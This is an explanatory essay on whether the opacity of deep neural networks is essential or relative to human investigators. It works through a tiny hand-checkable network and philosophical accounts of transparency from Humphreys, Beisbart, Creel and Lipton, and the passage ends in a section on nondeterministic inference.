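# Essential and relative opacity of deep neural networks

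## What a trained neural network is, and why it is called opaque

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many multiplications and additions. The result depends on other numbers, called weights, which a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets by trial and correction. Deep neural networks stack many layers of this arithmetic and are now used in chatbots, translation services and image recognition. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it and, given time, redo every step of its calculation with pencil and paper. But nobody can say in general why a large network answers as it does, which is why people call such systems opaque, or black boxes.

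This opacity may be essential, meaning that no method available to humans could remove it, or relative, meaning that better tools, more effort or a different investigator would remove it. Which of these is true affects how much anyone could know about AI systems more capable than people.

### Neurons, weights and activations

The building block of a network is the neuron, a name left over from a model of nerve cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. The modern version no longer draws on biology. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, describe it as a small computing unit that takes a list of input values, multiplies them by specific weights and produces a single output value. Along the way the unit adds the products together, often adds a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a non-linear function. A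 common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)

The kink at zero makes the network non-linear. Without some non-linear step, a hundred layers could compute nothing that one layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The neurons in a layer process the same inputs in parallel, and their outputs become the inputs of the next layer. The difference between weights and activations matters throughout the debate about opacity. The weights (a term that often includes the biases) stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the neurons' outputs for a particular input, and they change with the input.

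### A network small enough to run by hand

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, as test cases for interpretation. One of these networks has two neurons, ten weights and no biases, and its task is to find the position of the smaller of two numbers. It is a recurrent network, so it reads its inputs one at a time, uses the same weights at each step, and carries its activations (the "hidden state") from one step to the next.

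The ten weights fall into three groups:

- Two input weights, +1 and −1, carry each incoming number to neuron 1 and neuron 2.
- Four recurrent weights carry the old hidden state into the new one: neuron 1 receives −1 times its own old value and +1 times neuron 2's, while neuron 2 receives +1 times neuron 1's old value and −1 times its own.
- Four output weights turn the final hidden state into two scores, one for each position. The first score is neuron 1 minus neuron 2, and the second is neuron 2 minus neuron 1.

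The position with the higher score is the answer.

Suppose the network reads the inputs 3 and then 1, with its hidden state starting at (0, 0). The input weights turn the 3 into (+3, −3), and the ReLU replaces the −3 with zero, so the hidden state becomes (3, 0). At the second step, the recurrent weights turn (3, 0) into (−3, 3), and the new input adds (+1, −1), giving (−2, 2). After the ReLU, the hidden state is (0, 2). The output weights turn this into the scores (−2, 2). The second score is higher, so the network's answer is the second position, which held the 1.

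Other pairs, including negative numbers, come out right too:

| Inputs | Hidden state after the first input | Hidden state after the second | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | second |
| 1, 3 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) | first |
| −2, 5 | (0, 2) | (7, 0) | (7, −7) | first |
| −1, −4 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (−3, 3) | second |

The steps above describe what the network does, and a little algebra explains why it works. If the inputs are *a* and *b*, the two neurons hold ReLU(*a*) and ReLU(−*a*) after the first step, one of which is always zero. Subtracting the second from the first gives *a*, whatever its sign. The recurrent weights do this subtraction in both directions, delivering −*a* to neuron 1 and *a* to neuron 2. Adding the new input gives totals of *b* − *a* and *a* − *b*. The ReLU splits the difference into a positive and a negative part, and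 the output weights recombine them, so the final scores are *b* − *a* and *a* − *b*. The first score is higher exactly when *b* is greater than *a*, that is, when the first number is smaller.

Someone who has followed this can tell, without running the network, that it will handle any pair of unequal numbers, which no list of examples would establish. They can also tell that removing the ReLU would break it. The hidden state after the first step would be (*a*, −*a*), the recurrent weights would double the *a*, and the network would end up comparing *b* with twice *a*. On the inputs 2 and 3 it would then give the wrong position. Because the network has only ten weights, a person can keep in mind both the numbers and the reason they work.

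### An algorithm nobody wrote

Those weights are round numbers because ARC's researchers set them by hand, after taking apart a trained network of the same shape. The trained network's weights were messier but had the same pattern of signs, and it got about one pair in 13,000 wrong. It learned to subtract during training, without anyone programming it to.

Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights and improves them gradually. The program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. This procedure is called gradient descent. For example, suppose a neuron multiplies its input by a weight of 0.5, the input is 2 and the right answer is 3. The output is 1, and the squared error is 4. The slope of the squared error with respect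 to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. Because the slope is negative, increasing the weight reduces the error. Increasing it by 0.8, one tenth of the slope's size, gives a weight of 1.3, an output of 2.6 and a squared error of 0.16. In a network with many layers, the program has to trace the error back through all of them to find each weight's slope, and the standard method for this is backpropagation.

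The training process is not obscure. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that students in a first machine-learning course often have to write their own backpropagation, and that well-maintained public code exists for training a wide range of networks. They find the trained network opaque. People wrote the training algorithm, but the algorithm the trained network uses to get from inputs to outputs took shape as the weights changed. In the words of OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

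The philosophers Duede and Davey illustrate the contrast with a famous proof. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to help prove the four colour theorem, which is roughly that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Their program checked 1,834 particular graphs and ran continuously for more than a month. No human could check all those steps, but Appel and Haken knew exactly what the program was doing, since it followed a procedure they might have carried out themselves, only more slowly. Suppose instead that a mathematician trains a network to judge whether graphs are four-colourable, and that it has never yet made a mistake. The mathematician might be able to say which graph the network is processing at a given moment, but not how it is evaluating that graph. So the length of the calculation is not by itself what makes a trained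 network opaque, at least in the sense that interests Duede and Davey.

Knowing the training algorithm doesn't fill the gap. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports that Anders Søgaard distinguishes why a network gives a certain output for a certain input from why its weights took the values they did, given the training data. Gradient descent partly explains the weights. It explains very little about the outputs, because the same algorithm produces a network that compares two numbers and a network that translates German.

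### From ten weights to billions

The neural networks that most people have used are language models. A language model takes a text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The model first replaces each token in the text with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then passes these lists through many layers to compute the probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A chatbot produces its reply by repeating these steps. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the text "So long and thanks for" gives the word "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If "all" is drawn and added to the text, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

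Training is the gradual adjustment described above, on a vast scale. The network processes billions of words of text from the web, and after each wrong guess the program changes the weights to make the right word more likely. Later stages adjust the weights again, using examples of instructions and responses, people's preferences between answers, and problems with checkable solutions. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and the largest models have many trillions of parameters.

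A person reading one of Llama's weights every second, without sleeping, would need nearly 13,000 years to read them all. Still, a person can look up any single weight, and any single multiplication is as easy to check as the ones in the table above. Duede and Davey call this a "numerically trivial" kind of transparency: the weights are open to inspection, though nobody can survey them all. Someone with unlimited time could work through the arithmetic and arrive at the word "all" without knowing why the model produced that word. There is no counterpart to the few lines of algebra about *a* and *b*. Researchers have accounts of particular behaviours in some models, but no one has an account of a whole large model that would let them foresee its answers and failures as they can for the ten-weight network.

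### Three sources of opacity

The usual way to separate the reasons people call algorithms opaque comes from a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell. She identifies three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how machine-learning systems compute, in a very large number of dimensions at once, and how people reason. The philosopher John Danaher discusses all three in *What's happening inside the black box?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016). His example of secrecy is Google's PageRank, which the company guards partly from competitors and partly from people who would game the rankings. The remedy is legal or institutional, and he suggests giving auditors access to the system, much as regulators examine drugs. Lack of skill is a limitation of the audience. Most people would not understand algorithms any better if all the source code were published, so the remedies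 are teaching and good journalism. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that Burrell's aim was to match each source to its remedy.

The debate over essential and relative opacity concerns only the mismatch, which remains even without secrecy or a lack of expertise. Some developers release all their weights, so anyone can run the models on their own machines, but these open-weight models are no better understood as a result. Companies that keep their weights private do not claim to be withholding an explanation either. OpenAI, which has both the weights and the expertise, describes the product of training as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

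Writers who start from the same article by Burrell disagree about whether the mismatch is permanent. Danaher thinks that neither law nor education can fix it, because humans "cannot be made to think like a machine-learning algorithm (at least not yet)", and that the only solution is to build systems that don't rely on such mechanisms. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) is more hopeful, and treats both the mismatch and lack of skill as problems that designers can address by building systems that can explain themselves. That may be too optimistic, since an explanation that people can follow might not match what the network computes.

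*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes two levels of opacity. People competent to understand a system may fail in practice because it has too many weights and connections for anyone to examine, which seems like an obstacle that better tools could lower. The paper also makes the much stronger claim that machine-learning systems will often be opaque in principle, because they form their own models of patterns in the data. The small trained network from *AlgZoo* is evidence against the simplest version of this claim, since it also formed its own weights without being told how, and people still worked out what it does. If large networks are opaque in principle, it can't be only because they learned their own models.

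## Essential opacity and relative opacity

Anyone who claims that large networks are opaque in principle has to say to whom they are opaque, and what that person would need to know to remove the opacity. Most philosophers who discuss this start from definitions by the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. He had in mind computer simulations, such as climate models, in which a computer solves equations that scientists have chosen.

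### Humphreys' definitions

In the first version of his definition, from 2004, which Beisbart (2021) quotes in *Opacity thought through*, Humphreys calls the link between a simulation's initial and final states epistemically opaque on the grounds that the majority of the steps between them are "not open to direct inspection and verification". He doesn't specify in this version who is unable to inspect the steps.

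Five years later, Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, brought in a cognitive agent, X, and a time, t. A process is opaque to X at t when this agent "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". He added a stronger notion, essential epistemic opacity, for cases where "it is impossible, given the nature of X, for X to know" all of them. If E is the set of epistemically relevant elements, the two definitions come to this:

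- A process is opaque to X at t if E has at least one member that X does not know at t.
- A process is essentially opaque to X if X could not know every member of E without becoming a different kind of agent.

Only the weaker definition, relative opacity, includes a time t. An engineer who doesn't understand a network on Monday may understand it by Friday. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, calls this accidental opacity, because X can learn. Learning cannot remove essential opacity. Essential opacity means that X cannot know all of the elements together, so a process can be essentially opaque to a person who could know any one of them, such as a single weight of a large model.

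Humphreys did not restrict X, the agent in his definition of essential opacity, to humans. He distinguished a "hybrid scenario", in which people do science with the help of machines, from an "automated scenario", in which machines do all of it and human abilities stop mattering. A process could be essentially opaque to people and fully transparent to a machine with a better memory. Essential opacity is therefore also relative to a kind of agent, so the two terms are not simple opposites. Better tools, more time or more training can remove relative opacity, but only a change in the kind of agent can remove essential opacity. If "a different investigator" could include a superhuman AI, the same network could be both essentially and relatively opaque, so the contrast only works if the investigator stays human.

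### What X would have to know

Beisbart objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements are epistemically relevant. The same computation can be divided into large or small elements. If an element is large, such as all the work that goes into one simulated day of weather, there are few enough elements for a scientist to know something about each, and the simulation isn't very opaque. If an element is a single addition, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant.

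Networks raise the same difficulty. The layers of a large language model can be listed on a page, but no one could work through all its multiplications in a lifetime. Neither a list of the layers nor a list of the multiplications contains what people want to know. For example, someone could memorise every weight in the ten-weight network from *AlgZoo* without noticing that the weights subtract one input from the other.

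Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a revised definition of opacity in 2018. They treat a simulation as an argument whose steps justify its result, and call it opaque to X if X "doesn't have access to and can't survey all of the steps of the justification". On Beisbart's reading, the relevant elements are the steps that someone would have to check by hand. This definition suits simulations, where one worry is that the computer has solved the equations wrongly, but it suits trained networks much less well. A network can do every multiplication correctly and still give a wrong answer, because nobody wrote down equations for it to solve, so checking the arithmetic would show little more than that the hardware works.

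Beisbart thinks that checking the computations is not enough to understand even a simulation. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of a simulation's computations and has checked them. She may still not grasp that a variable went above 1 because of the values that three variables had one step earlier, and she may be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong. Because Susan has knowledge without understanding, Beisbart defines a method as opaque to the degree that people find it hard both to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. He deliberately avoids the word "impossible", since a definition that used it would rule out ever overcoming opacity.

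His main example is HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, which predicted that the global average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Knowing why the model gave that figure is not too hard, because the scientists know the starting conditions and the model's equations, and they have good evidence that the program solves the equations accurately enough. Understanding the figure is harder, because hardly anyone could say how it would change if the model treated clouds differently. A language model has no human-chosen equations for its subject matter, so even the easier explanation of why it gave a particular output is missing.

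The elements that matter in a network are therefore whatever a person must understand to explain its answers and predict how they would change. Whether people could ever understand those elements is a different question from whether they could read every weight.

### Five readings of "impossible"

"Impossible" is as vague as "relevant". It can mean at least five things, depending on who is trying to understand the network:

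| Who is trying | What they can draw on | What would show that it is possible after all |
|---|---|---|
| One expert today | Their own knowledge, before some deadline | A colleague explains the network to them |
| Any expert with present tools | Every method that exists now | Some laboratory already has a good explanation |
| A research community over decades | New concepts and methods, with people doing the interpreting | People eventually find an explanation |
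| Humans working with machines | All of this, plus programs that do part of the interpreting | A program finds an explanation that people can follow and check |
| Any bounded reasoner | Any finite memory and any finite amount of time | Any possible mind, human or not, finds an explanation |

If something is impossible for the agents in one row, it is also impossible for those in the rows above, but the reverse does not hold. So the failure of every expert in 2026 does not prove that a research community in 2050 will fail too. Nobody can observe that people will never manage something, so a claim about the lower rows needs an argument based on the nature of networks or of people.

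Many writers on opacity need only the upper rows. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) describes an inability to survey the steps from input to output in time for whoever is responsible for the decision. He sets aside whether the cause is physical reality or merely cost. He worries that when a process containing a language model fails, investigators can't trace the cause as they do after an air crash. That is a serious problem even if the opacity lasts only a few years, and in the comments under his post Schliesser does not rule out that the internal steps of language models will become easier to audit.

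Koskinen makes the stronger claim that an essentially opaque process can never become transparent to the agent. She concludes that scientists who use such systems have no colleague to trust who fully understands them. But this conclusion follows as long as nobody fully understands the systems now. Her evidence, that the systems are black boxes even to their developers, is also about the present.

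The claim that no method open to humans could remove the opacity of large networks has to hold for humans working with machines, because humans build machines. Restricting the claim to unaided people makes it easy to defend but not very interesting, since the same restriction would make bacteria essentially invisible.

People who think the opacity is relative need to make their case only for that same row, and they can concede everything above it. But they must show that a human ends up with the knowledge. If a program inspects a network and gives people a correct verdict whose reasons they can't follow, the network is as opaque to them as before. If we say that the person and the program together know the relevant elements, X is no longer a human being.

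The last row doesn't matter to the dispute about humans, but it would matter to someone who thinks that AI systems couldn't understand one another either. According to a famous theorem, no program on any computer, however powerful, can decide for every program and input whether that program will eventually stop on that input. But the theorem is about programs in general, and doesn't rule out a good explanation of a particular one.

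Humphreys wrote that "no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand" most simulations. This claim covers about what a research community can do now, but not what it could do with decades of work. He also made a surprising concession to two critics, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had asked what would follow if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that only simulations can handle today. Humphreys answered that the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would disappear. A mathematical discovery could therefore remove an opacity that he called essential, without any change in human nature. The most charitable reading is that people still couldn't follow the computer's many steps, but would no longer need to know them. Researchers who try to interpret networks hope for a similar discovery, one that does for a large network what a few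 lines of algebra did for the ten-weight one.

### A proof too long to check by hand

Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem is a hard case for all these definitions. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that it was not surveyable, meaning that mathematicians could not definitively check it by hand. Paul Teller replied a year later that Appel and Haken did survey all the cases, with the help of a computer. Tymoczko and Teller agreed about what had happened but disagreed about whether the computer counts as part of the investigator. The proof was never opaque if the computer does count, but otherwise it is opaque and will probably remain so.

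Under Humphreys' definition, whether a proof is opaque can depend on the agent. He notes that one agent may consider a step part of a theorem's justification while another finds it so trivial that it can be left out. A mathematician who understands how a program handles one case of a proof might regard the other cases as repetition, and so know everything relevant about the proof without having looked at most of it.

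In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel considers printing out every case that such a program solved and checking it line by line. For some programs this would take too long. Even if it didn't, she points out, people who had checked every line might still not understand how the steps interact or how much each contributed to the result. This second problem doesn't arise for Appel and Haken's proof, because they knew what their program was doing and why, but both problems arise for a trained network.

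### Slowing the computation down

In his 2004 book, Humphreys thought that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a human could, in principle, examine each step. Creel disagrees. She argues that the obstacle is length rather than speed, because examining every step of a long program could take more than a human lifetime. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs.

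Working through a language model's computation by hand would take far longer. Llama 3.1 405B performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token it reads, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need thousands of years to process a single token.

No one person could do those multiplications in a lifetime, but some 40,000 people, each working eight hours every day, could do them in about a year. Work was divided in a similar way during the French Revolution, when a large number of human computers calculated giant mathematical tables for the new decimal system. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, another of Schliesser's blog posts, describes how each of them needed to understand only their own step, while a master mathematician could survey the whole. The people working through Llama would have no one who could survey the whole calculation.

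Creel's point about lifetimes therefore defeats the thought experiment for a single reader, and her point about interacting steps defeats it for any number of readers. Neither point shows that the opacity is essential, because someone might later discover the scheme, as ARC's researchers did with their small trained network. By 2009 Humphreys himself was less tolerant of such idealisations, and he dismissed as a "philosophical fantasy" another writer's claim that people could in principle work out any simulation without computers. This dismissal is hard to reconcile with his own slowed-down computation.

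### Another person's brain

Human experts are opaque too. A patient can't survey the steps by which a doctor reaches a diagnosis, and neither can the doctor, since people can learn little about what their brains are doing through introspection. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schliesser's post, suggested that relying on a language model involves much the same opacity as relying on an expert, and Schliesser agreed.

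Networks are easier to inspect than brains. A researcher with the weights can record every activation, run the same input again and switch off any neuron to see what changes, while no scanner records every neuron of a living human brain. But people can answer questions about what they did. A second commenter, D. S. Battistoli, observed that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy acted as it did, and that no known auditor could do this for a language model. He admitted that the officials might lie or misremember.

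The comparison with human minds is a good reason not to panic, since people have always depended on minds they couldn't see into. But it is little help in judging whether the opacity of networks is permanent. Much of a brain's opacity comes from lack of access, which better instruments might remedy. Neuroscientists with a perfect recording of a brain would then be roughly where researchers interpreting networks are now. They would have all the data but no general account of why the person answered as they did.

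### Greif's case against the dichotomy

In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif attributes much of the disagreement to unstated assumptions. Some people treat opacity as a technical problem with a technical solution and others treat it as essential, often without saying which agent or part of the system they mean.

He holds that opacity is essential exactly to the extent that an agent cannot realistically overcome some set of real-world constraints. He notes that writers specify the agent differently. Humphreys allowed for agents of any kind, Beisbart considers only humans, and Carlos Zednik considers particular stakeholders with particular knowledge and aims.

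Greif's account of opacity in parts of a system starts from the ordinary use of models in science. Scientists accept that some of a model's inner workings are opaque, as long as this doesn't obscure the elements that matter for understanding the phenomenon. In a computer model, those elements are rarely the basic operations. A digital computer uses the same small set of operations whatever it is modelling, and different sets of operations can do the same higher-level job, so the operations alone do not determine what the model represents. People have to establish that by interpreting the output at a higher level. A system can thus be opaque in its arithmetic and fairly transparent in the elements that matter, or the reverse, and either can be a matter of degree. Greif still thinks the gap between operations and meaning is hard, perhaps impossible, to close at the level of the operations themselves.

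A defender of essential opacity can accept most of this. How high people can jump is a matter of degree, yet there is a height nobody will ever clear. Understanding of large networks might likewise improve for decades and then level off, short of what anyone would need to foresee their failures. But Greif's argument does require the defender to specify the level at which networks are opaque. It would be a real discovery that people can't find out which algorithm a network's arithmetic carries out, while the fact that they can't follow all the arithmetic is true but uninteresting.

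The defender should avoid the word "realistic". What is realistic changes with technology, so on Greif's reading a network could be essentially opaque in 2026 but not in 2040. That brings back the time t, which Humphreys had left out of the stronger definition, and makes essential opacity hard to tell from relative opacity. A more stable definition would rest on lasting features of people, such as how much they can hold in mind at once. The defender would then need to argue that those features still set the limit when people can write things down, divide the work and build machines to do part of it. Limits on memory look like a poor basis, since notebooks and computers already get around many of them. Limits on the concepts people can form look more promising, and Humphreys moved in this direction in 2017, when he and Alvarado defined opacity for representations that are not open to human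 scrutiny and interpretation.

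## Functional, structural and run transparency

Anyone who calls neural networks opaque has to say at what level, and later writers on these networks have often borrowed their levels from Creel. Her 2020 paper distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is being able to explain how the code brings that algorithm about. Run transparency is being able to reconstruct what happened on one occasion when a particular machine ran the program on particular data. Like the rest of this debate, her scheme leaves out opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill.

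Creel's scheme draws on David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr held that people can understand an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Creel likens functional transparency to Marr's level of algorithm and run transparency to his level of hardware. She names no counterpart for structural transparency, perhaps because nothing in a brain corresponds to source code. Her scheme also has no separate category for Marr's top level, the problem. This omission doesn't matter for a climate model, because scientists chose the problem. For a language model, "predict the next token" correctly states the problem posed in the main phase of training, but knowing this does little to explain why the model gave one answer and not another.

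### Kludges, cosmology codes and cosmic rays

Ordinary software is usually functionally transparent, because a programmer picks an algorithm and then writes code for it. Software can lack this transparency when nobody picked the algorithm. Creel's example is genetic programming, in which a computer assembles programs from random fragments, tests them against each other on a task, and makes new programs by swapping and mutating parts of the best ones. People know what class of algorithm the process will produce, but they may not be able to understand the particular algorithm that results.

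Functional transparency can also decline in code that people wrote themselves. Climate scientists build their models out of smaller models of the oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. They keep adding more, and each addition tends to break something that someone then patches. Programmers call such a patch a kludge, meaning that it makes the program work but has no principled justification. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that kludges accumulate until nobody can tell how much each sub-model contributes to the whole model's successes and failures, and that for some climate models nobody could ever find this out by any method. Creel agrees that kludges do damage. A model may have a simple algorithm on paper, but the program computes that algorithm plus its patches, which together may amount to a different algorithm.

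She counts this as functional opacity. Yet she also classes the ability to trace a success or failure to one sub-model, which Lenhard and Winsberg wanted, as a version of structural transparency. So the same patches hide both the algorithm and how the parts produce it, and the two forms are less distinct than their definitions suggest.

Her example of structural opacity comes from cosmology. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project to map galaxies, computed the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS, written in C, and CAMB, written in Fortran. The results disagreed, and the comparison exposed coding errors and inaccurate numerical integration that, according to Creel, the field had not known about. The survey's paper, *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2017), describes the comparison as one between two larger analysis frameworks, CosmoSIS and CosmoLike. It lists faults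 in both, including "subtle coding errors that would have likely remained hidden" without thorough testing. In both accounts, the scientists knew exactly what they wanted to calculate but not how their code calculated it, and they hadn't been able to learn this by reading the code.

Creel illustrates run transparency with telescopes that hang from balloons and measure the faint radiation left over from the early universe. At that height, powerful cosmic rays hit the electronics and flip bits, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. A perfect understanding of the algorithm and the code would not reveal that this had happened on a particular flight. The teams therefore use circuits that resist flips and can detect and repair those that occur.

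Bad data can spoil a run too. Some American courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will offend again, and the scores often count previous arrests. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same crimes, the scores will be biased against that group. Nobody could discover this from the code without also knowing how the police collected the data.

### Why one form does not bring the others

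Creel claims that a person can have any one of the three forms of transparency without the others. Knowing the algorithm doesn't reveal how the code works, because programmers can write the same algorithm in many languages and arrangements of parts. Knowing the code line by line doesn't reveal the algorithm either. Here she disagrees with Humphreys, who expected that someone who could break a model into acceptable steps would thereby understand the whole. Neither kind of knowledge would reveal a hardware error during a run, such as a flipped bit.

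If the forms of transparency are independent, researchers can pursue only the one they need. She gives two examples of tools for neural networks and similar systems, though neither fits her categories neatly.

LIME is a program that explains a single decision of another program. It looks at the other program's outputs for inputs close to the one in question and fits a simple weighted list of factors to them. A doctor might learn that the system diagnosed flu because of sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue. Creel treats this as a limited kind of functional transparency, though she concedes that the diagnostic system never builds such a list and works by weighing hundreds or thousands of tiny factors. This concession seems to weaken her claim more than she allows. The list may describe well how the system behaves for patients similar to this one, but the doctor still doesn't know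 which algorithm the system carries out.

The other is Google's DeepDream. Researchers started from images of random noise and altered them step by step to match what an image-recognition network classified as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached, and the researchers guessed that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel classifies this as run transparency because the researchers learned something about the training data. That makes sense only if training counts as a run, as it probably should. She says researchers typically fix such errors by retraining the network on better pictures rather than editing its weights, because it is hard to identify the group of neurons responsible.

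### Lipton's tests

Computer scientists had their own vocabulary before Creel wrote. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three ways in which a model might be transparent:

- Simulatability: a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Lipton suggests as a test that someone could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
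- Decomposability: each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. One node of a decision tree, for example, might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a unique solution.

Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to take in than a compact neural network. He adds that what counts as "reasonable" is subjective, but only within several orders of magnitude, because human abilities are limited.

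Lipton's third term, "algorithmic transparency", can confuse readers because Duede and others use "algorithmic" for what Creel calls functional transparency, which covers the algorithm that the network learned. Lipton means the training algorithm. He thinks deep learning lacks transparency even there, since nobody can guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem. This is compatible with Duede and Davey's view that training is transparent, because researchers know the steps of gradient descent without fully knowing why they work as well as they do.

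Creel objects that Lipton's test can be too easy to pass. If following one input to its output were enough, a badly tangled program would count as transparent as long as one route through it was short, such as a route that leads straight to an error message. If the test required following every route, nobody could do it, or know that they had, without some map of the parts and how they interact, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. She calls having this map structural transparency, and thinks it keeps the best of simulatability and decomposability. But it lacks the clear pass mark of Lipton's test by hand, because "understanding how the parts bring about the result" comes in degrees.

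### From ten weights to an open-weight language model

The ten-weight network passes all of these tests because people know that it subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign, and they know what each weight contributes.

A run of the network can still surprise someone who knows all this. Many language models do their arithmetic in bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits and keeps fewer than three decimal digits of precision. If the ten-weight network receives 1.001 and 1.003 in that format, both round to exactly 1, so the scores are equal and the network can't identify the smaller number. Finding the cause requires knowing how this machine stored these inputs, because the error isn't in the algebra or the weights.

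Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. People also have the code that runs it and know its architecture (the order of the layers and the type of calculation in each), so in principle they could write the whole model as one enormous formula. In that sense, they know which algorithm it carries out.

Functional transparency, as Creel defines it, requires more than this. It means knowing the "high-level, logical rules" by which a system turns inputs into outputs, and nobody knows these rules for Llama. People can't say which rules lead from a legal question to Llama's answer, or whether the model uses the same rules when someone rewords the question.

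Lipton's criteria give the same result. A person would need thousands of years to work through one token, far more than the "reasonable" time that simulatability allows. The model also fails decomposability. Its inputs are intelligible pieces of words, but a typical weight has no meaning that anyone can state. A map of the modules helps less than it does with a climate model, where one module represents clouds, because nobody assigned a subject to layer 40 of a language model. Creel argues that the working units of deep networks are so small, simple and numerous that a diagram of them explains little.

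### Does losing the algorithm mean losing the structure?

Creel and Duede disagree about whether neural networks are structurally transparent. Creel allows that, at least for smaller networks, a person with the weights could trace every neuron's response to a new image and so predict how the network will classify it. "In this sense", she writes, it is possible to know how the code carries out the algorithm. She argues that people still lack functional transparency, because they can't say why the network gets the image right. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, draws the opposite conclusion about structure from Creel's definitions. He argues that if nobody knows which algorithm the network learned, then nobody knows how the weights carry it out. Duede and Davey later make the same inference, writing that networks are opaque at the level of the algorithm "and,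 thus, at the structural level".

Taken literally, the definitions favour Duede, because someone can hardly know how the parts bring about an algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. Creel argued against Humphreys that checking every line may not show how the steps interact, and she treated that as a failure of structural transparency. A person who traces a small network's arithmetic is in the same position, so her argument also counts against her here. For networks, she seems to use a weaker sense of structural knowledge, in which it means knowing the wiring and being able to follow it.

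If Duede is right, the forms of transparency are less independent than Creel claims. Someone must know an algorithm to know how a given program carries it out, but can know the algorithm without knowing how the program does so, as the cosmologists did. This hardly matters for climate models and cosmology codes, where people chose the algorithm. For large networks, it means that the lack of functional transparency and the lack of structural transparency are one large gap in understanding, where Creel's scheme suggests two.

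But people can understand some parts of a network before they understand the whole, so structural knowledge of those parts doesn't have to wait until the algorithm is known. ARC has a 432-weight network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. The researchers have a good approximate account of five of its sixteen neurons (one tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest), but they still can't fully explain why the network is as accurate as it is. If structural knowledge were impossible until the algorithm was known, nobody could ever work out the algorithm from the weights.

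### One prompt, eighty answers

Run transparency matters in everyday uses of language models, not only in specialized work such as operating telescopes. Chatbots choose their tokens at random, so users don't expect the same reply twice. Developers can turn this randomness off by setting a number called the temperature to zero, which makes the program always choose the most probable token. The same model should then give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

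The clearest measurements are in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed in how they gave Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 continuing "New York City".

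The root cause is rounding. Computers store most values with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 1,230 and 23.4, it rounds the result from 1,253.4 to 1,250, and subtracting 1,230 then leaves 20. If it subtracts 1,230 from 1,230 first and then adds 23.4, it gets 23.4. The lab added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

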